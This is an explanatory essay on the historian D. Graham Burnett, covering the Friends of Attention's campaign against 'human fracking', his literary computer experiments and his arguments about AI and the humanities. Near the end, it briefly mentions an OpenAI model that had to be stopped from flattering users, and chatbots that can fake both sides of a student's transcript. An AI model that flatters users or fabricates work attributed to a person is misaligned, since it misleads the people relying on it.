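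The theses total fewer than 650 words. They describe true attention as endangered by market forces and call for "sanctuaries" where people can protect it and for a shared ethics of attention. A reviewer for The Common Reader found the book slender and gentle, after fearing a massive tome or a rant.

Peter Schmidt, a former student of Burnett's, turned the theses into travelling workshops in 2022. He found that he needed "four levels of explanation" to get people to come, and that a school was easier to understand. The Strother School of Radical Attention opened in Brooklyn in 2023. It is named after Matthew Strother, a young member who died that year. Nalencz, who helped to found the school, had noticed that the Birds were academics and artists, and mostly white. He thought the people losing most were young and poor, with phones but few books. The school runs workshops in New York public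 schools, free "attention labs" and evening courses for adults. Blackman attended online workshops that cost $99.

At a workshop Heller visited, Schmidt asked about fifty people to fix their eyes on one spot and then notice something at the edge of their vision. Since their eyes had stayed still, he then asked what had moved. Another group went out to a balcony and studied the city in the black screen of a switched-off phone, much as tourists once used the Claude glass. *Winter of the Mind* (2024), in New York Review of Architecture, describes an exercise in which a reporter was told to follow only what drew her attention. She stepped into a Manhattan street towards some crushed flowers and was almost hit by a car.

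### Human fracking

The Friends of Attention call what they oppose "human fracking". Oil companies frack by pumping fluid into rock at high pressure to force out oil and gas. According to a toolkit for organisers from Penguin Random House, devices pump a constant flow of content at people, which breaks their attention into small pieces that platforms can sell to advertisers. In January 2026 the group published *Attensity!*, a book-length manifesto edited by Burnett, Schmidt and Alyssa Loh, a filmmaker who had co-directed a film of the theses. The title revives a term from the laboratory of Edward Titchener, an early psychologist who studied attention by having people observe their own.

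Ten days earlier the three editors had set out the historical argument in the New York Times. *The Multi-Trillion-Dollar Battle for Your Attention Is Built on a Lie* (Burnett, Loh and Schmidt, 2026) begins with laboratories that reduced attention to what they could measure a person doing at a machine. James McKeen Cattell flashed letters at people for a fraction of a second and counted how many they could repeat. He called this the "span" of attention, meaning how much someone could take in at a glance. The term later came to mean a length of time, largely through military research. During the Second World War, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed submarines by having hundreds of recruits watch a clock whose hand occasionally jumped two steps at once. After about half an hour, they began to miss many of the double jumps.

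If the hand jumps twenty times in each half hour, and a recruit catches eighteen jumps in the first and fourteen in the second, his score drops from 90 to 70 per cent. The air force needed to know about that drop, but the score doesn't show what he was thinking about when he missed the other six jumps. Mackworth's successor, Donald Broadbent, depicted attention as a valve that lets some information through and keeps the rest out. The essay contrasts this with St Augustine, for whom attention brought people closer to God, and with the French philosopher Simone Weil, who made it the source of truth, beauty and goodness.

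*Machinic Attention and Its Adversaries* (e-flux, 2026), another of the Friends' manifestos, denies that the science is wrong, useless or a conspiracy. It argues that whoever pays for research shapes what gets studied, and that Buddhist monks with the American military's research budget would have produced a very different science of attention. This is plausible, and the wartime record supports it. On this view, the lie in the essay's title is just the belief that the kind of attention laboratories measured is the only kind.

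Companies could then put a price on what laboratories had measured. The best evidence for this is in Burnett's earlier essay, *Fracking Eyeballs* (2023). In the 1890s Harlow Gale, a psychologist in Minnesota, ran more than three thousand trials in which people glimpsed a magazine spread and reported what they had noticed, and he wrote of the "attention value" of parts of a page. In 1925 Howard Nixon hid behind a shop window in Harlem that he had decorated to look like a giant face. When a passer-by came close, he dropped two advertisements into the eye sockets and recorded which one the person looked at, and for how long. By 1940 Herman Brandt had tested about 200 people with a camera that tracked their gaze by light reflected off the eye, using a bead on the forehead to correct for head movements.

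Brandt wanted to know whether large advertisements were worth the extra money. For example, if a full page costs $200 and readers look at it for three seconds on average, while a half page costs $100 and gets two seconds, the full page costs about $67 per second of looking and the half page $50, so the half page is the better buy. This calculation also gives the seller a unit of attention to charge for. Dentsu, a large advertising agency, now calculates a similar "effective attention cost" per thousand showings of an advertisement.

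These experiments make the story in the Times essay look too tidy. Gale and Nixon were selling measured attention to advertisers well before Mackworth built his clock, and Cattell supervised a dissertation comparing advertisements, so there was a market almost from the start. The link from the radar screen to the phone is much weaker. The essay connects them through slot machines, which use carefully timed feedback to keep gamblers playing, but it does not show that the designers of social media learned anything from Mackworth. The advertising history is enough to support the essay's argument without him.

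People in the business also know that they are not measuring all of attention. Mike Follett runs Lumen Research, which tracks eye movements through phone cameras and supplies data to Dentsu. He told Heller that people can look without seeing and see without looking. His data suggest that social media is one of the worst places to advertise, because people scroll too fast to notice anything, and that the space beside a long, absorbing article is one of the best. If he is right, fragmenting attention hurts advertisers too, which the fracking metaphor does not explain.

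#### Willpower and the collective remedy

*Attensity!* tells readers that they get stuck in endless feeds because they are up against trillions of dollars, military-grade technology and thousands of highly paid engineers, not because they lack willpower. The Friends add that people would also be unable to resist breakfast cereal if a company could put heroin in it. The Times essay estimates that the industry is worth $7 trillion and gives the combined market value of the world's six largest companies as $19 trillion. These figures show that the companies are rich, but they don't measure how well an app controls people.

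The evidence of harm has a similar gap. The book's first chapter, which Rowe (2026) reprinted in *An excerpt from The Friends of Attention's Attensity!*, reports that suicide attempts and persistent hopelessness among high-school students rose by 40 per cent in ten years. It lists this alongside loneliness, political contempt and dread about the climate, but does not estimate how much of it phones caused.

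Gloria Mark, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, doubts that users have so little control. She told Blackman that some people have a lot of trouble staying away from social media, while others come and go as they like or never use it. Kristin Lawler, a sociologist who teaches at the Strother School, replied that nobody chose to have banking and car repair move onto digital platforms, and that no individual can reverse the change. But someone who needs a phone to pay a bill may still be able to put it down afterwards. People cannot opt out one by one, as Lawler says, but they do differ in how much they scroll, so the book goes too far when it tells every reader that willpower is not the problem.

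Mark's criticism is awkward for the Friends because their Times essay uses her research. In 2004 she found that people stayed on one screen for an average of two and a half minutes before switching, and her more recent figure is forty-seven seconds. The essay cites this decline as a sign of the crisis, then argues that real attention cannot be measured with a stopwatch.

The Friends of Attention conclude that individuals cannot win alone and need a movement, which they call attention activism. The one-page manifesto at the centre of their book *Attensity!* (2025) divides it into study, coalition-building and sanctuaries. The Times essay adds parent activism, new laws and regulation. *How can we defend ourselves from the new plague of 'human fracking'?* (2026), which the Friends wrote for The Guardian, cites as precedents the environmental movement, which barely existed in 1950 and was a global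 force by 1970, and American medicine's turn against smoking, which took less than twenty years. These cases show that opinion can change fast. But campaigners against smoking could use lung cancer counts as evidence, and a movement that distrusts counting will find it harder to prove its case to a legislature.

### The reception of *Attensity!*

The launch, at a church in Greenwich Village, sold out, with a queue around the block. Reviews were mixed. The Chicago Review of Books (2026) liked the advice to notice how the present feels before planning a digital detox. Publishers Weekly's unsigned review, *Attensity!*, called the book "terminally vague". The reviewer pointed out that attention is "literally instrumental" in one place and "no mere tool" in another, and complained that the authors offer little hard research and make a supposedly collective programme look like a personal practice.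 The Friends answer that statistics are part of the problem, since they turn people into data. That explains why a definition of attention might have to be broad, but it does not excuse a contradictory one. The history in Burnett's essays would have been a better answer, since it contains plenty of hard research.

A review in Public Seminar said that the book contradicts itself. The book is critical of short attention spans but comes in ten-page bursts, with the manifesto reprinted in coral type twenty-two times, and the movement recruits on social media. The Friends admit to borrowing "the very tools that are harming us". Schmidt told Blackman that the repetition was deliberate, with a different line highlighted each time so that turning to the next chapter would feel like clicking a link. The reviewer also objected to a passage about "a billion vegetative humans", arguing that many of those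 people go online because they are tired, lonely and short of money. This criticism is the most damaging because the Friends themselves say that users are not to blame.

Jennings (2026), writing in UnHerd, thought the mission was important and good but could not tell how "radical" attention differed from what contemplatives have always practised. He disliked the book's idea of a "gym for the mind", because a gym is an artificial place for repetitive exercise, and wondered why the Friends had not thought of a church or a school. He preferred the novelist Joshua Cohen's ironic history of attention, which left him thinking that people should read some real literature and stop paying so much attention to themselves. The Friends would accept part of this, since in their e-flux manifesto they tell readers to stop worrying about their attention spans and count daydreaming, gardening and pickup soccer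 as forms of attention.

Blackman tried one of the school's exercises on a group of writers in a Los Angeles park. They read a passage from *The Little Prince* and then each spent four minutes attending to something nearby, such as a tree or an abandoned basketball. Jason Rogers, a journalist and Olympic fencer, found the exercise helpful but called it "old sauce, new bottle" because it seemed much like meditation. The Birds respond to this criticism by pointing to the conversation they hold afterwards, which some of them consider the most important stage and what separates their practice from mindfulness. Mary Dahm, another writer in the group, most enjoyed the talk at the start, when everyone admitted to having the same problem.

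## How Burnett came to write about AI

Burnett entered the public debate about AI in April 2025, when The New Yorker published his essay *Will the Humanities Survive Artificial Intelligence?* By then he had been experimenting on and off with computers and literature for sixteen years, mostly in art magazines and sometimes under invented names. The early pieces are playful, but in each one Burnett has a machine do part of the reading or looking and observes the result.

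### Three early experiments

The first was a game called Novel Chess. *Reading to the Endgame* (Burnett and Walter, 2009) describes a program that turns any two novels into a game of chess. W. J. Walter, a philosopher and programmer in Paris, had taught the young Burnett to play.

The program counts the pairs of letters in each book and assigns the sixty-four most common to the squares of the board, starting in the centre and spiralling outwards. In *Sense and Sensibility*, "he", "th", "er" and "in" go on the four central squares. To make a move, the program searches White's book for a pair that marks a movable piece, then reads on to a pair that marks a square the piece can legally reach. It does the same for Black with the other book. In a game between Jules Verne's *Voyage au centre de la Terre* and *Sense and Sensibility*, the "au" in Verne's title marked a pawn and the "tr" in "centre"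 marked the square two ahead of it, which made a real but unusual opening.

Burnett and Walter took the idea from stylometry, the statistical study of style, which assumes that writers leave an unintended signature in features like sentence length and letter frequency. They ran several thousand games with fifty-five works in five languages, and about 30 per cent ended in checkmate. A version that chose its moves at random reached checkmate in slightly over 40 per cent of games, so the letter patterns in the books did affect the play. Burnett and Walter had half expected no difference. They did not disclose their explanation, but a likely one is that prose repeats the same common pairs, so the pieces move back and forth until the program declares a draw. By their figures, about half of all games ended in a draw other than stalemate.

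None of this shows that the program picks up an author's voice. French novels did best, and Burnett and Walter suspected that such national differences came from each language's letter frequencies.

In *The Great Gatsby Plays To Mate*, Shahade (2010) asked Burnett what the game added to the idea of artificial intelligence. He replied that he and Walter were more interested in "intelligent artifice". Their models were the Oulipo writers, a French group who liked mathematical rules and story-making machines. He also admitted to some cheating, because they were so annoyed when Kafka's *The Metamorphosis* beat *Huckleberry Finn* that they altered Twain's first chapter until *Huckleberry Finn* won.

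The second experiment was a piece of art criticism, *Screen Capture* (Burnett, 2015), in which Burnett discusses *Grosse Fatigue*, a thirteen-minute film by the artist Camille Henrot, in an online chat with a program named CRITBOT. He introduces CRITBOT as a prototype museum guide that will compete in 2017 for the Loebner Prize, an annual contest for the chatbot that best imitates human conversation. But he thanks Yara Flores, his pseudonym, for her help, so he probably wrote both sides of the chat. His curriculum vitae dates the piece to 2016 and lists it as "an experiment with artificial intelligence".

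Henrot's film shows windows opening one over another on a computer desktop while a voice recites creation myths. Burnett tries to describe it as he watches but keeps getting distracted. He answers an email, watches clips of sawfish, looks up the dancer whose hand appears in the last shot, and reads a botany article about counting the juice sacs in an orange. To open the article, he has to prove he is human by typing a house number from a Google street photograph, which helps automate Google's maps. CRITBOT keeps prompting him for his perspective and tells him that "Machines never get distracted". Burnett answers that people built machines to be "the tireless form of ourselves". Ten years later, one of his worries about chatbots was their patience.

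For the third experiment, Burnett used a real AI system, DALL-E 2, OpenAI's program for making pictures from written descriptions. In *Chaos Bewitched Moby-Dick and AI* (2023), published under the name Eigil zu Tage-Ravn, he used it to reconstruct a painting that exists only in Melville's novel. His curriculum vitae lists zu Tage-Ravn as a pseudonym. Burnett introduced the piece under his own name, as the series editor, and wrote that zu Tage-Ravn had a houseboat in the Netherlands.

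The painting hangs in the Spouter-Inn and is so dark with smoke that Ishmael cannot tell what it shows. He opens a window, asks the old men at the bar, and finally decides that it shows a whale hurling itself at a wrecked ship. Burnett first gave DALL-E 2 one sentence of Melville's description. The pictures looked wrong, so he added "an oil painting of", then "nineteenth-century", then "nautical". Next he pasted in the whole paragraph, picked the most plausible result and asked for variations on it. He repeated this until he saw a whale's tail rise out of black water and twist into a heart.

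In the introduction he borrows from the German philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer, who held that people understand the past when their own outlook meets that of another time. Burnett adds that this "cannot be mechanized". His experiment fits the claim, because a person made every choice. Ten rounds with three variations each would allow 59,049 sequences of choices, and somebody who hopes for a whale will keep choosing the pictures that look most like one.

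### Chatbots and attention

By 2025 Burnett had a political reason to care about chatbots. The Friends of Attention were campaigning against human fracking, which he thought chatbots would be very good at. A social media feed holds people by giving them more to look at, and a chatbot can also hold them by seeming to pay attention to them.

Daily Nous' *Teaching Humanities in the AI Era* quotes a passage from the New Yorker essay in which he calls chatbots the "killer app" of the attention economy. He describes them as "algorithmic pseudo-persons" with infinite patience, who know everything about everyone and will "of course" end up extracting money from their users. Some call this new business the "intimacy economy", but he thinks "human fracking" is more accurate. The Friends' manifesto in e-flux later listed "super-intelligent AI" among the tools that turn people's ability to care into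 profit.

In his course "Attention and Modernity", Burnett asked students to have a conversation with a chatbot about the history of attention, edit it down to four pages and hand it in. The students already knew the subject in some depth, so they could judge how the chatbot handled it. The exercise also had them use a technology that the course had taught them to distrust.

He read the results on his living-room couch and called it "the most profound experience of my teaching career". He felt he was watching the birth of a new kind of creature, and a generation meeting it for the first time. He called the creature, among other things, a sibling, a rival and "an alien familiar". In a hostile review, *The Humanities Will Survive AI, But Only If Teachers Let It*, Meyrat (2025) reports that some of the transcripts made Burnett cry. Burnett had also asked an AI imitation of himself about his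 own subject. He found that the answers "weren't me" but were good enough to interest him.

Burnett thought his colleagues were pretending that nothing had happened, and he called the idea of banning AI tools and carrying on as before "madness". Res Obscura's *AI makes the humanities more important, but also a lot weirder* quotes a passage about a Princeton department whose draft policy against AI, read literally, would have stopped teachers from setting any assignment about it. The department later revised the draft. When outside reviewers urged the history department to deal with AI at once, the suggestion got a "notably cool reception".

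He concluded, "You can no longer make students do the reading or the writing." He thinks teachers can now only give students work they want to do and help them to want it. He takes his definition of education from the literary theorist Gayatri Chakravorty Spivak, who called it the "non-coercive rearranging of desire". He answers "In one sense, absolutely" to the question of whether AI means the end of the humanities.

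### What AI leaves to the humanities

Burnett set out the other sense in an interview with Henry Moses, a former student, published in September 2025. He had long complained that the humanities copy the sciences, and he now argues that AI has made this a poor strategy. The sciences aim at what he calls positive knowledge, which holds whether or not anyone cares about it. If machines can largely find and express such knowledge, a humanities department that produces nothing else has little left to offer. He hopes this will push scholars back to "the other stuff", and he thinks art holds a space for it.

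He draws on Gadamer again to explain the other stuff. Early modern scientists learned to turn experience into knowledge through experiments, and whatever in experience would not fit an experiment was left to poets. Burnett thinks the part left to poets matters more. He says understanding is an event that happens to a particular person with a particular standpoint. For example, a chatbot can correctly summarise what St Augustine wrote about distraction, but the summary cannot give a student the experience of reading the *Confessions* and coming to see her own distraction differently.

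On this view, education means forming people who are "equal to the conditions of human freedom". Burnett doubts that universities can still credibly claim this as their main business, because they cost too much and a brutal job market forces students to treat a degree as an investment in themselves. He expects thousands of new schools to do this work instead, many of them unaccredited. He calls this a "Cambrian Explosion", after the burst of new animal forms more than 500 million years ago. The schools might teach the young or the old about attention, the environment or AI. He counts the Strother School as one of them.

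Burnett's argument depends on separating the production of knowledge from the formation of people, which is hard to do, as his own career shows. His undergraduate work on lens grinding gave him a thesis of the kind he now thinks a machine could largely produce, but it also helped make him a historian. He partly allows for this when he says that long, absorbed reading always trained attention and that people are noticing this only as such reading disappears. But if reading and writing form people, the new schools will also have to get students to do both. The schools will need money too, and Burnett says only that it will come from many different sources.

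### Objections

Daily Nous, a website for philosophers, recommended the essay but said its advice was easier to give than to follow. Philosophers already try every semester to give students work they want to do, it said. Burnett's students were at Princeton, apparently in a small class, while more than 99 per cent of American undergraduates attend less selective places. Many of them have jobs, want the degree mainly for a career, and have endless entertainment on their phones. Their teachers may have 240 students in a course and teach several courses at once.

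The best reply to the post came from the philosopher Jake Wright, who teaches ethics in several sections of 35 students on a public campus where every student is in the health sciences. His course centers on a project in which students work out their own view of a flourishing life, and he agrees with each student in advance on what they must do for a given grade. He reports "EXPLOSIVE" results and less temptation to use AI. This is only one teacher's account, but it suggests that the approach can work without Princeton's money or students.

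Another reader of the post pointed out that Burnett could have been reading work that came entirely from chatbots. The conversations would be easy to fake, because a chatbot can write both sides, including the student's doubts and second thoughts. This matters more here than with an ordinary essay, because Burnett was moved by the thought of a young person talking with a chatbot. A teacher with a small class can check by asking students about their transcripts, but with 240 students, five minutes each would take twenty hours.

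Benjamin Breen, a historian who had relied on Burnett's dolphin chapter for his own book, was more sympathetic. Writing in Res Obscura, he agrees that AI has already transformed the humanities, and argues that it makes humanistic skills more valuable. When OpenAI had to stop one of its models from flattering users, for example, its first fix was to rewrite the model's instructions in plain English. Breen also builds history games with AI. In the first, the player is an apothecary in Mexico City in the 1680s, and in one session the system let her sail to England and take tea with a strangely welcoming Isaac Newton. He tied the second, about the young Darwin in the Galápagos, closely to Darwin's writings, which gave the system less room to invent. He would use it alongside reading, discussion and an in-class essay.

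But Breen also thinks chatbots are doing serious damage, because students who can skip the effort may never find out what concentrated intellectual work feels like. His greatest fear is that Princeton students will get thoughtful assignments while pupils at an underfunded public high school benefit little. A philosophy teacher in the Daily Nous comments similarly worried that the humanities would again become a pastime for the elite. Burnett's thousands of schools would not obviously prevent this, since people who already want to study are the most likely to find them.

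Meyrat, an English teacher writing for The Stream, a Christian website, rejects the exercise altogether. He says Burnett has made plagiarism compulsory, and compares the assignment to learning the guitar by playing a video game. Students write to work out what they think, so a student who lets a chatbot do the writing has not done the thinking. This is a good argument against giving up essays, but a weaker one against this assignment, which came after the students had studied the topic and required them to question the system and cut the result to four pages. Meyrat is right that a short essay in class would show more reliably what they knew.

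### Style Wars

In *Style Wars*, Burnett (2026) looked back on the response to his New Yorker essay eighteen months after it appeared. Some readers told him he had given them hope, and one called him "a herald of death". The message that intrigued him most came from a bot. It had attached a written reply to his essay and asked for his opinion, but he declined to read the reply.

He uses the story to set out what he will not discuss. He accepts that the machines "may go rogue and kill us all someday", but says that machine consciousness and "AI-invented neurotoxins" are "above my paygrade". He explains that he is a college history teacher who works in the classroom, not in cybersecurity. He therefore takes no side on how likely an AI catastrophe is or what anyone should do about it. He had been just as reticent about what whales might be saying, but he is more cautious here than in the 2025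 essay, in which he felt he was watching the birth of a creature.

Burnett describes "mounting chaos" on campus. Machines are now so good at writing, mathematics and science that teachers can hardly tell whether students are learning anything without watching them work. In 2026 Princeton's faculty voted to bring back exam supervisors, after 133 years under an honor code that let students take exams unsupervised. The Daily Princetonian's *AI-related Honor Code cases climb in latest five-year report* (2026) shows that the vote came as more AI cases were reaching the student committee that enforces the code. Evidently some Princeton students cheat with AI, although Daily Nous had supposed they were unusually easy to interest in their work.

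The vote also qualifies Burnett's claim that teachers can no longer make students write, because they still can if they watch the students do it. Burnett now agrees, but he calls watching "super inefficient" and points out that universities have not taught this way for about a century. Supervision suits a three-hour examination much better than writing a term paper or reading a long novel, so his original claim still holds for most of the work humanities students do at home.

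Teachers have turned to software to detect AI-written essays. Older plagiarism detectors compare an essay with an archive of existing texts, so they miss chatbot prose, which is new. AI companies could add a watermark, a subtle pattern in the choice of words or letters that another program could detect, but Burnett says they have mostly refused because it would hurt business. He is much more impressed by Pangram, an AI system that has learned to recognise the writing of other AI systems. He says it has a "nearly magical" ability to find a single machine-written sentence in a paragraph of human prose, and that nobody knows how it does this.

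His enthusiasm is based on a teacher's impression, not a test, and even a detector that is usually right can lead to false accusations. If 180 of the 200 students in a course write their own essays, and the software wrongly flags one honest essay in a hundred, it will flag about two honest students on every assignment. Those students will find it hard to defend themselves if nobody knows why the software flagged their essays.

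Pangram and Novel Chess are both based on the assumption that prose carries a statistical signature its author did not intend. Burnett used this idea in 2009 to move pawns, and his colleagues now use it to detect cheating. According to the summary that accompanies *Style Wars*, however, people may not be able to tell AI work from human work, and the question is whether they need to, or instead need more appreciation for style. Appreciating style might be enough for a magazine reader, who can enjoy a good sentence without knowing where it came from, but a teacher needs to know because a grade certifies that a particular student did the work.
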